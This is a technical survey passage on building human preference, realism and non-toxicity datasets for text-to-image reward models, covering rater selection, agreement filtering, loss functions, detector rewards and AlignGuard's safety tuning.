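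The choice of generators has a similar effect. HPD v2 has images from nine generators plus captioned everyday photographs from COCO. Only four of the generators appear in the training data, so the other five can test whether a reward model works on unfamiliar images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, extended the range to 16 generators in their dataset, HPDv3. They also added choices made by users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and 57,759 high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the scale. They selected these photographs from about 5 million web images by keeping those that scored highest on an aesthetics predictor, so the upper end of the scale depends partly on that predictor. They had to retrain it on 20,000 newly annotated images because, according to the supplement to *HPSv3*, the open-source version strongly favoured oil paintings.

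*HPSv3++* (2026) describes HPDv3++, a dataset with six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, all generated by Qwen-Image. Preference tuning also compares images from a single generator. A reward model trained on pairs from a weak and a strong generator learns an easier distinction than the one it needs for tuning.

### Pairs, rankings and the question put to raters

Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats in a pilot: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last format gave the highest user engagement and the best agreement between raters. For HPD v2, one annotator instead ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts, which yields six pairs per prompt and 645,090 in total. Ten annotators ranked each of the 400 test groups, adding another 153,000 pairs. The total of about 798,000 overstates the number of independent judgements, because the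 six pairs from one ranking all come from the same person looking at the same four images.

A tie doesn't show whether both images were excellent or both were terrible. Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* (2024) let volunteers distinguish the two cases by answering "both good" or "both bad". The dataset is small, at 10,000 pairs, and the work was again unevenly divided. Some of the about 250 volunteers each gave more than 5,000 of the roughly 30,000 responses.

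In Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), annotators compare pairs of images instead of rating each from 1 to 10, because an annotator's standard drifts, even within one session. The comparisons form a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs images with similar results so far, which avoids most obvious mismatches. Each annotator completes a whole tournament alone, because pooling several people's judgements in one tournament gave inconsistent rankings.

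The main preference datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Size | Images | What judges decide | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (2023) | 25,205 choices | Stable Diffusion | which image to refine | 2,659 Discord users |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 training examples | Stable Diffusion variants | which image they prefer, or a tie | 4,375 web users |
| HPD v2 (2023) | about 798,000 pairs | nine generators, everyday photographs | a ranking, mostly by looks | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers |
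| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million pairs | 16 generators, high-quality photographs | which image they prefer overall | 9 to 19 screened annotators for most pairs |
| HPDv3++ (2026) | about 212,000 pairs | Qwen-Image | aesthetics and prompt following, separately | annotators, with two automated checks |

Preference datasets give raters quite different instructions. HPD v2's guidelines ask raters to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". A better-looking image with fewer faults should rank above one that matches the prompt more closely, and the prompt decides only when two images look about equally good. For example, when the prompt is for a cat with two horns, the guidelines put a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurred, malformed picture that follows the prompt better. HPDv3's instruction tells raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the text together and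 to "choose the one you prefer", and warns them not to judge only by the match between text and image. Baidu's instruction asks only which image "looks more aesthetically pleasing".

HPDv3++ has a separate aesthetics label, but its definition covers plausible anatomy, physical common sense, realistic texture and the absence of obvious AI artefacts. Much of this is realism, so a generator could raise its aesthetics score by drawing better hands, without changing composition or colour.

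### Who the raters are

Pick-a-Pic's users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The researchers banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe content, ran several copies of the application at once or judged implausibly fast. Anyone else could take part, so the dataset reflects the tastes of early image-generation enthusiasts.

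HPD v2 used 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, none with special training in art. Fifty of them were 35 or younger. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. A candidate whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still pass by explaining them well, which is sensible because a person with unusual preferences isn't necessarily careless.

Ma and colleagues used a stricter test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, with an agreement rate of about 80%, and each candidate had to match the artists' answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test keeps out people who click carelessly. It also selects for people whose taste resembles the artists'. A careful person who agrees with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass about 12% of the time, compared with about 63% for one who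 agrees on 80%.

The supplement to HPSv3 reports that 56.13% of the annotators were women and 43.87% men. 88.95% were between 18 and 40, and the largest age group, 21 to 30, made up 38.65%. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. The supplement presents this mix as an advantage because it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". That may suit an advertising tool, but it gives older people's tastes little influence on the scores.

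### What discarding disagreement does to the data

Ma and colleagues set an agreement threshold of 90% for HPDv3. Of the newly annotated pairs, they used only those with a confidence score of at least 0.95 to train their reward model, HPSv3. This score isn't simply the share of raters who agreed, since in one example in the supplement it was 0.98 when eight of nine raters (88.9%) gave the same answer. The supplement also describes the answers in its examples as identifying the synthetic image, although the instruction was to choose the preferred one, so it is unclear exactly how the filter works.

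Filtering pairs by rater agreement removes close calls. Suppose 70% of raters like saturated colours and 30% like muted ones. A pair that differs only in saturation splits the raters about 70 to 30, so the filter drops it. A pair with one sharp and one blurred image splits them 98 to 2 and stays. The remaining pairs provide plenty of evidence about blur but no direct evidence about saturation, yet a reward model trained only on them must still score both saturated and muted images. If the saturated images in those pairs are also sharper, the model may learn to reward saturation itself, perhaps far more strongly than a 70% majority would justify. If all the votes were kept, it would learn only a modest score gap for the disputed pair.

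The discarded pairs are also an unrepresentative sample. In HPD v2's test set, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A strict filter therefore keeps mostly comparisons between images of clearly different quality. But a developer tuning one generator needs to distinguish between images of similar quality, where people disagree most.

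There is a good case for some filtering, because part of the disagreement comes from tired or careless raters, and one person's vote on a close pair is weak evidence of what most people prefer. The confidence filter also covers less of HPSv3's training data than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Of about 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 come from the newly annotated part of HPDv3. A separate model selected another 250,000 from HPD v2, and the other 620,000 come from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney. Most pairs in this last group were judged by only one person each, so a lot of disagreement remains in the training data.

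After people had judged the pairs in *HPSv3++*, the researchers ran two automated judges, a vision-language model and the older HPSv3, and dropped every pair on which both disagreed with the human. *HPSv3++* calls this filter conservative, but it cut the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000. Many of the dropped labels were probably mistakes, but others may have been dropped because the older models share a bias, and those would be the most useful for training a new reward model.

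Pick-a-Pic keeps the ties and an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can study differences in taste as well as the average. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding out 50 pairs per user for testing. This would be impossible with HPD v2, whose makers didn't record which annotator made which choice. Pick-a-Pic's makers acknowledge that unsafe images and prompts remain despite its safety filters, and illegal material later turned up in the dataset.

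### Fitting the reward model

PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. One encoder turns the prompt c into a vector, another turns the image x into a vector of the same length, and the score is

s(c, x) = E_text(c) · E_image(x) · T

where T is a learned scaling factor. Before fine-tuning, the score measures how well the image fits the text. Training on preferences shifts the vectors so that images people chose lie closer to their prompts than images they rejected. HPS and HPS v2, the reward models trained on HPD v1 and v2, work the same way. Fitting such a model is cheap, and PickScore took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

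For each pair, the model converts the two scores into a predicted preference p̂₁ = σ(s₁ − s₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the label p:

L = p₁ log(p₁/p̂₁) + p₂ log(p₂/p̂₂)

The label is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. When the user prefers one image, one term of the loss is zero and the rest reduces to the usual −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

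If the first image scores 2.0 higher than the second, the predicted preference is σ(2.0) = 0.88 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, if the user chose the first image, and −log 0.12, or about 2.13, if the user chose the second. For a tie, the loss is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.88) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.12), or about 0.43, and training pulls the two scores closer together. The model therefore learns from ties when a difference doesn't matter to people, information that HPD v1 lacks.

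HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, and adds a small network that turns its output into a score. CLIP compresses the prompt and the image separately and compares them only at the end. A vision-language model processes them together, so it can relate a phrase in the prompt to a particular part of the image.

Ma and colleagues also changed the loss. For each image, HPSv3 outputs a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and spread s, instead of a single score. The predicted preference is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over scores r₁ and r₂ drawn from the two images' distributions. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice.

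If the means in the earlier example differ by 2.0 and each score has a spread of 1.5, the predicted preference for the first image drops from 0.88 to about 0.77. The loss rises from 0.13 to about 0.26 if the rater agrees with the prediction, but falls from 2.13 to about 1.5 if the rater disagrees. The loss is therefore lower with a wide spread when an image's labels are hard to predict, and with a narrow spread when they are consistent. As a result, a few contradictory labels distort the scores less. The cause of the conflict can't be determined from the spread, because careless clicks and real differences in taste both widen it.

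The new loss helped less than the new backbone. Compared with the ordinary pairwise loss, it raised accuracy on HPDv3's test set from 76.3% to 76.9%. The largest gain was on Pick-a-Pic, from 70.6% to 72.8%, which makes sense because each label there comes from one user. Under the same training conditions, a CLIP backbone reached 63.5% on HPDv3, and a smaller vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%. Accuracy depended on the training data as well as the backbone. When Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 64.9% on HPDv3. On Pick-a-Pic's own test set it scored 70.6%, about the same as PickScore.

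Reward models also need updating as generators improve, and training only on new images can make a model forget what it learned from the old ones. *HPSv3++* addresses this by comparing two gradients at each step: g_new, which would reduce the error on the new dataset, and g_ref, which would reduce it on the old one. If they point in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part:

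g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

For example, if g_new is (2, −1) and g_ref is (0, 1), the update becomes (2, 0). The model still learns from the new data, but to a first approximation the step no longer makes it worse on the old data.

### How accurate the predictions are

On HPD v1, where most choices were between four images, HPS predicted the user's favourite 43.5% of the time. People guessing the same choices were right 42.0% of the time, an aesthetics predictor 31.4%, and random guessing 26.1%.

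In 2023, PickScore reached 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, against 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for the older aesthetics predictor, which did no better than chance. (Chance is above 50% here because the scoring gives half a point when either the prediction or the label is a tie, but not both.) Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman, but the human judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind when they wrote their prompts. The test set also has only 500 examples, so each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The safest reading is that PickScore predicted a stranger's choice about as well as another person could.

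Ma and colleagues compared the main reward models on four test sets. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Test set | Aesthetics predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | MPS | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | **67.5** | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 63.1 | **72.8** |
| HPD v2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 83.5 | **85.4** |
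| HPDv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 64.3 | **76.9** |

The scores depend heavily on how difficult each test is. The aesthetics predictor appears useless on Pick-a-Pic but beats ImageReward on HPD v2, even though it doesn't receive the prompt. HPD v2 compares images from generators of very different quality, so appearance alone often shows which image people preferred. Human agreement also varies by test. According to Wu, Hao and colleagues, two people agree on 65.3% of pairs in ImageReward's test set and 78.1% in HPD v2's. HPSv3 scores 66.8% on ImageReward's test set, which is close to the agreement between two people, so a much higher score might not be possible without knowing who is judging.

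*HPSv3++* reports the highest recent figures, with 86.7% on HPDv3, almost 10 points above HPSv3. On its own test sets it reports 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for prompt following. These are the developers' own results, and they warrant caution. Those test sets went through the same automated filter as the training pairs, so they exclude every case where people contradicted both automated judges. The model also estimates from each image how capable its generator is. HPDv3 mostly compares images from different generators, so some of the gain there could come from recognising which generator's images people usually prefer.

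A highly accurate model can also have a consistent bias. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that HPSv3 favours attractive images that don't follow the prompt, and used Gemini 3 Flash, a general vision-language model, as its main judge instead. Kirstain and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this bias in PickScore, which sometimes chose the prettier image over the more faithful one. HPSv3's bias is unsurprising, because the instructions for both HPD v2 and HPDv3 warned raters against relying too much on the prompt.

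### The quirks of off-the-shelf aesthetics predictors

Baidu tested three existing aesthetics predictors before building its own, and found that each overrates certain kinds of image. LAION-Aesthetics overrates AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots. ArtiMuse and UniPercept, two newer predictors, both overrate black-and-white photographs. ArtiMuse also overrates candid pictures, such as amateur photos of group dancing in public parks, and UniPercept overrates everyday snapshots.

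To measure the problem, Baidu built ERIA-1K, a test set of 1,000 images that people sorted into ten tiers. About half are photographs, and the rest include illustrations, posters and miscellaneous web images. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor's scores and the human tiers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor | Rank correlation on ERIA-1K |
|---|---|
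| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.29 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 |
| Baidu's own (ERNIE-Image-Aes) | 0.74 |

The low scores of the first three show how poorly a predictor can transfer to images unlike its training data. If a developer filters a mixed collection with a single cut-off, a predictor that overrates anime will fill the filtered set with anime. Baidu attributes the LAION predictor's bias to training data from communities that share AI-generated images. This can explain only part of the bias, because more than half of the rated images in the second version were real photographs.

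Baidu's lead also calls for caution because its predictor started from ArtiMuse and learned from judgements collected with the same tournament method as the test set. The test's annotators had backgrounds in fine arts, design and photography, many of them from Chinese art academies, and had passed a screening for aesthetic sensitivity. Baidu introduced the screening because it found that training alone couldn't reliably improve people's judgement. The people in the park might well rate their dance photos higher than these annotators did.

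## Collecting judgements of realism

Datasets use the words "realism", "fidelity" and "authenticity" for three different properties, and a generator can improve on one while getting worse on another. Realism still seems more factual than attractiveness, which people can disagree about without anyone being wrong. For example, a rater can check whether a hand has five fingers.

### Three meanings of realism

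*Freedom from visible defects* means the image has no malformed details, such as a hand with six fingers or garbled lettering on a shop sign. *Physical plausibility* means the scene could exist, with shadows and reflections where they should be and objects supported where they need to be. *Resemblance to a camera photograph* means a viewer could believe the image came from a camera.

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "a man drinking coffee by a window" and returns what looks like a slightly grainy phone picture. Nothing in it is malformed, including the man's face and hands. But his shadow falls towards the window behind him even though sunlight is coming in through it, which is physically impossible. A watercolour of the same scene with the shadow corrected would be plausible and free of defects, but it would not look like a photograph.

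If a developer only asks raters "How realistic is this?", some will check the hands, some the lighting and some the skin texture, so the developer can't tell which property the generator is learning.

### Authenticity ratings

The simplest method is to ask people to score images. For the *AIGCIQA2023* dataset, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had six generators each make four images per prompt for 100 prompts, or 2,400 images in total. Twenty-eight graduate students rated the images from 0 to 5 for technical quality, authenticity and match with the prompt.

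Some students mark more strictly than others, so the researchers standardised each student's marks. They subtracted the student's average, divided by the student's standard deviation to get z, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 (z + 3) / 6

If one student's marks average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, a mark of 4.2 gives z = 1.5 and a score of 75. A mark of 3.5 from a stricter student, with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, also becomes 75. This makes the students' marks comparable, but the scores are relative to this set of images. A score of 75 means that an image looked more authentic than most of the 2,400, which came from early generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion. Images from today's generators might mostly score high, and the scale would then barely separate them.

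The question also combines two properties: whether an image looks real and whether students could tell that it was AI-generated. A clean cartoon doesn't look real but may show no sign of AI, while a portrait with waxy skin can be lifelike and still obviously AI-made. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an extended dataset, AIGCIQA2023+, that instead defines authenticity by naturalness and harmony. The dataset's 16,800 written explanations could help show what raters had in mind.

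Authenticity is harder to predict than technical quality. Among the automatic predictors that Wang and colleagues tested, the best rank correlation with the students' scores was 0.80 for quality and 0.67 for authenticity.

A generator tuned on such ratings could raise its score by avoiding difficult subjects. For example, it could produce close-ups of faces against blurred backgrounds, with the hands outside the frame. Its ratings would then improve even if it drew hands as badly as before.

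### Marking the faulty regions

A developer can't tell from a single score what is wrong with an image, so *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He et al., 2023) asked annotators to point out the faults. Its dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic. Three annotators per image clicked on each implausible spot, and each click became a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The three annotators' discs were averaged into a heatmap, which is highest where all three saw a fault. The annotators also rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, prompt following, aesthetics and overall quality.

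The 27 annotators spent about 3,000 hours judging the images' realism, or a little over three minutes each time one of them examined an image. The researchers found only about 10% of the images free of faults.

The supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists what counted as a fault: distorted bodies and objects, garbled text, unrealistic content that the prompt didn't ask for, and excessive blur. The plausibility score therefore measures both visible defects and physical plausibility. It may penalise a real photograph of a dancer blurred by movement, although pictures with only one part in focus were acceptable.

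Separate plausibility labels were necessary. PickScore, the reward model trained on people's overall choices in Pick-a-Pic, produced scores that had a correlation of only 0.01 with the plausibility labels, even though the images came from the same dataset. A model that Liang and colleagues trained on the new labels reached 0.69.

They used this model to select images for fine-tuning Muse, a non-diffusion generator. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one if its predicted plausibility was above 0.8. Six annotators then compared the fine-tuned Muse with the original on 100 new prompts. The annotators found the fine-tuned version's image more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible in 17%, with little difference in the rest.

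This selection method drops every prompt for which no image passes the threshold. Those are probably the hard ones, such as crowds or hands using tools, so the generator gets the least training on the subjects it draws worst. A generator rewarded for having few marked regions could also learn to hide hands, for example in pockets. The annotators strengthened this incentive by marking faces and hands more often than necessary, though the researchers considered the problem minor after giving them regular feedback. Heatmaps can also guide repairs. In the Muse examples, the generator redraws only the marked region, which leaves less room for avoiding difficult subjects.

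*Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes a later, larger dataset built with the same approach. It reports 1.5 million annotations, including heatmaps, from more than 150,000 people. With so many annotators, the results depend less on a few people's habits, but training and correcting each one would be hard.

### Real photographs as the upper anchor

Ma and colleagues automatically captioned the photographs in HPDv3 and had generators make competing images from the captions. The photographs therefore provide a standard for measuring how far the best generated images fall short of a photograph, which can't be learned by comparing generated images only with each other.

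The annotators chose the image they preferred overall, so a real photograph can lose to a prettier generated image. Because an aesthetics predictor selected the photographs, a reward model trained on them learns to recognise striking ones. A generator could then raise its score by copying the lighting and shallow focus of stock photography.

The reward model could also learn cues unrelated to realism. The caption describes the photograph, so the photograph will usually match it better than a generated image. Real and generated files may differ in compression or resolution. To test realism with photographs, a developer should include ordinary snapshots, save all images in the same format and ask annotators which image came from a camera.

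### Detectors as a reward

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced human judges with detectors, models trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator gets a higher reward when a detector assigns a higher probability to its image being real. Z-Image's reward for images that don't look AI-made has a similar purpose.

RealGen combines three scores. Forensic-Chat, a detector based on a vision-language model, looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is σ(L_real − L_fake), where L_real and L_fake are the values it calculates for the answers "real" and "fake", and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. OmniAID, the other detector, responds to noise and frequency patterns that people can hardly see, and its score is 1 minus the probability that the image is fake. The third score measures how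 well the image matches the prompt, because otherwise the generator could score well with realistic images that ignore it. RealGen standardises each score across a group of images and adds the three together.

The researchers first trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts, then a LoRA adapter for FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs. For comparison, they also tuned FLUX.1-dev on two ordinary preference rewards. The table shows these runs' results without the prompt rewriter. Effort is a detector that they did not use in training. GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, chose the more realistic image in each comparison with a real photograph.

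| Reward used for tuning | Effort's average "real" score (%) | Wins against real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 14.85 | 12.61 |
| PickScore | 12.75 | 22.96 |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 19.12 |
| Detectors | 31.71 | 43.41 |

The score from Effort, a detector not used in training, more than doubled with the detector reward, so the generator learned more than the weaknesses of the two detectors used in training. However, Effort isn't a fully independent check, because members of the RealGen team also worked on all three detectors, which may share faults.

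The two preference rewards lowered Effort's score but raised the win rate against photographs. The rewards may have removed visible faults while adding hidden traces, or GPT-5's realism judgements may partly reflect attractiveness. These figures include no human judgements that could test either explanation.

Detectors also give conflicting scores. GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI generator, scored 75.63 on Forensic-Chat, the highest of the four commercial models, but only 5.70 on Effort, below the much older SDXL's 8.44. A single detector's score is therefore a poor measure of how real an image looks to people.

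A generator can exploit this reward by changing faint noise patterns to score well on OmniAID, without making its images look any more real to a viewer. The prompt rewriter learned to add phrases such as "shot on iPhone" and imperfections in the scene. This produces more lifelike pictures, but a user who wanted a studio portrait might get a phone snapshot. The visible signs that Ye and colleagues list don't include impossible shadows or reflections, so the reward may do little to make images physically plausible.

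### Why aesthetic preference pulls against realism

Most real photographs are not especially attractive. They have uneven skin, harsh light and cluttered backgrounds, which can lower their aesthetic scores. Ye and colleagues argue that a candid snapshot can be highly realistic and still get a low preference score, which pushes a tuned generator towards artistic or anime styles.

Their results suggest that realism and preference scores conflict only beyond a certain point. Tuning on detectors without the rewriter barely changed FLUX.1-dev's HPSv3 score (13.58 before, 13.61 after). Adding the rewriter raised the win rate against real photographs from 43.41% to 50.15%, but lowered the HPSv3 score to 11.11. Removing greasy skin may improve both detector scores and people's opinion of a picture, whereas making the picture look like an everyday snapshot probably lowers its preference score.

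The company Krea tried to solve this problem through its choice of training data. Krea and Black Forest Labs developed FLUX.1 Krea together and released it on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*). The model was meant to avoid the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. According to that summary of Krea's account, developers had concentrated on correctness and neglected aesthetics.

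Automatic filtering was another cause of the look. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a retelling of the team's account, reports that the LAION aesthetics predictor, which developers commonly use to select training images, strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. It also argues that taste is too personal to reduce to one number, and that avoiding the look requires selecting data carefully and checking the model's output.

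Krea relied on people to choose high-quality images, then applied preference tuning. The result reflects a deliberate taste, which Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* calls a very specific, curated visual feel. Ye and colleagues object that this method is expensive and depends on the annotators' preferences. That is true, but detectors also depend on human choice, because somebody selected the photographs used to train them as examples of real images.

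Krea still considered the problem unsolved when it introduced its next model in May 2026. It wrote that most image models tend to return something "polished, safe, and nice" when users want a particular style (Krea, 2026).

### Attractive faces seem more real

Beauty can also distort realism labels in the opposite direction. Makowski and colleagues briefly showed people pairs of real face photographs and misleadingly asked them to classify each as real or AI-generated. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a strong linear relationship in this experiment between how attractive a face was and how real it seemed. AI defects can't explain this, because every face was real.

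People who label images usually have more time and know the images are generated. Mannering and colleagues therefore ran a study closer to those conditions. They told 47 participants that all the faces were AI-generated and had each person rank the faces in 20 sets of four, although two faces in every set were real photographs. Participants tended to give the higher rank to whichever real face they found more attractive, even when told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference.

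The study assumes that the real photographs were of similar technical quality, but they came from a collection of celebrity pictures in which the more attractive faces may also have been better lit. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so the ranking could have influenced their ratings. Still, two experiments with different designs support the same conclusion.

So a realism label for a face partly measures beauty. A generator tuned on such labels could raise its score by making people better-looking, without removing any defects. Its pictures as a whole would then be less realistic, because the people in them would be more attractive than those in ordinary photographs. Developers can reduce the problem by having raters compare several versions of the same face, or by requiring them to identify a specific fault before lowering a rating.

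### When the images succeed

Even perfect realism labels wouldn't prevent misuse. If people can't tell a generated image from a photograph, someone can use it as false evidence of an event or as a portrait of a person who doesn't exist.

Some results are already close to this point. RealGen with its prompt rewriter won 50.15% of comparisons against real photographs, about what guessing would produce, although the judge was GPT-5. In the face study, where the judges were people, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate Elo ratings, in which equal scores mean equal chances of winning. Under the fidelity instruction, the real photographs had no advantage in perceived quality. They scored 1,499 and the generated faces 1,501, even though the researchers had picked the more attractive real faces and the less attractive generated ones. The participants weren't trying to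 spot fakes, and all the images were portraits, so this doesn't measure how often people are fooled in daily life.

Automatic detection is one defence, and tuning a generator with detectors as rewards directly weakens it. A developer who releases such a generator also releases a tool for evading detectors, including some that the generator was not trained against. Detector developers can retrain on the new images, but generator developers can then use the improved detectors as rewards.

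Provenance marking can identify a generated image even when the picture has no visible flaws. The generator's operator can attach a cryptographically signed record of how the image was made, or embed an invisible watermark in the pixels. Camera makers can also sign genuine photographs. Taking a screenshot often removes the signed record, and a person running an open model can leave out the watermark, so an unmarked image may still be AI-generated. If the generator itself produces the watermark, a detector used as a reward may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of a fake, and tuning would then teach the generator to remove it. Adding the watermark after generation avoids this.

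## Building non-toxicity data and tuning on it

Ordinary preference data contain few examples of harm because most prompts and most of the resulting images are harmless. Suppose that 2% of a generator's images are harmful, at random, and a developer makes two images per prompt. Only about 4% of the pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) would then contain one harmful and one harmless image, so annotators would have to look at about 25,000 pairs to find 1,000 that could teach the generator about harm.

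Rating unsafe images can also distress the raters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people rated images that others had submitted as unsafe. Raters first saw only the prompt and could skip the image. The researchers also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to psychological support. Letting people skip is right, but the most disturbing images may then get fewer ratings, mostly from people who mind them less.

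Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a developer can't collect examples, have people rate them or use them as rejected images in training. Because of obstacles like this, many developers use models to write the prompts, generate the images and supply the labels.

### Making harmful and harmless pairs by machine

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, built a dataset called CoProV2 in this way:

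1. They started from a list of 723 harmful concepts that a language model had written for an earlier dataset, CoPro. Each is a keyword in one of seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.
2. A language model wrote short scene descriptions around each keyword. These are the harmful prompts.
3. A language model rewrote each harmful prompt without the harmful content, which gave a matching safe prompt.
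4. The generator that they wanted to tune made one image from each prompt.
5. The image from the safe prompt became the preferred one and the other the rejected one.

This produced 23,690 prompt pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. An image's label depends entirely on which prompt it came from, and no person chose between the images.

That guarantee is weak because automatic detectors flagged only 43% to 51% of the images from CoProV2's harmful prompts, though this is better than the 23% flagged for the earlier dataset. When an image wasn't flagged, either the detectors missed the harm or the pair contrasts two harmless pictures. The rewriting instructions also call for a very positive sentence, which may even reverse the original meaning, so the two images can differ in mood as well as in harm. A generator tuned on them might learn to make scenes more cheerful. The keyword list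 also contains questionable choices, such as "leftist" in the hate category.

### How AlignGuard tunes the generator

AlignGuard uses DPO, which makes the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one. Write p_U and p_S for the harmful and safe prompts, and x_U and x_S for their images. The loss has two parts:

L = L_DPO(x_S over x_U, given p_U) + L_DPO(x_S over x_U, given p_S)

The first part trains the generator to respond to a harmful prompt with the harmless image. On its own, this would also train it to ignore prompts. The second part therefore uses the same two images with the safe prompt, where the harmless image is the one the user asked for. When the researchers left out the second part, the detectors flagged 16% of the tuned generator's images, compared with 7% when they used both parts, and its images for everyday captions matched the text less well.

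Language models usually refuse harmful requests, so the researchers also tried using a visual refusal as the preferred image. After tuning with a plain black picture, 21% of images were flagged, compared with 16% for a warning sign over the harmful image. The matched harmless picture probably works better because it differs from the rejected one mainly in the harmful content.

Whether a picture is harmful often depends on context. A knife is harmless in a kitchen, for example, but not in a scene of harassment. Liu and colleagues suspected that one adapter would handle all these distinctions poorly, so they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the seven categories. Each took about two hours to train on a single GPU for Stable Diffusion and about 18 hours for SDXL.

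They then merged the seven adapters with a method they call Co-Merge. It runs 100 harmful prompts through the generator with each adapter in turn and records how strongly every unit responds. For each unit, the merged adapter copies the weights from whichever adapter had the strongest response at that unit on the most prompts. If the violence adapter has the strongest response at a unit for 48 prompts, the sexual-content adapter for 30 and the others for 22 altogether, the merged adapter takes that unit from the violence adapter.

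Copying units avoids the dilution caused by averaging. The detectors flagged 7% of images after Co-Merge and 14% after plain averaging, though averaging preserved image quality slightly better.

Training a separate adapter for each category and then merging them also helped. A single adapter trained on all categories left 16% to 22% of images flagged, depending on the category, compared with 4% to 9% for the merged adapter. But the categories are less distinct than this design implies. On sexual prompts, the hate adapter reduced flagged images to 11%, while the adapter trained on sexual content reduced them only to 16%. Each adapter may partly learn a general shift away from disturbing pictures.

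### What AlignGuard achieved and what it cost

The table shows results before and after tuning. The first three columns give the percentage of images that the detectors flagged on harmful prompts. People wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, and neither set was in the training data. The last two columns use captions of everyday scenes. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real photographs, so lower is better. CLIP score measures how closely the images follow their prompts, so higher is better.

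| Generator | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51 → 7 | 36 → 11 | 52 → 16 | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51 → 12 | 35 → 12 | 55 → 17 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 49 → 9 | 31 → 8 | 47 → 11 | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

The reduction was large on every set, including the two with unfamiliar prompts. It also held for 200 concepts missing from the training data (41% before, 6% after, on Stable Diffusion 1.5) and for prompts disguised by attack software to get past safeguards. Image quality fell slightly for the two older generators and more for SDXL, whose FID rose by about 9%. SDXL's images for the same prompt also became slightly less varied. A bigger adapter cut the flagged share on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3% but further reduced quality and prompt following.

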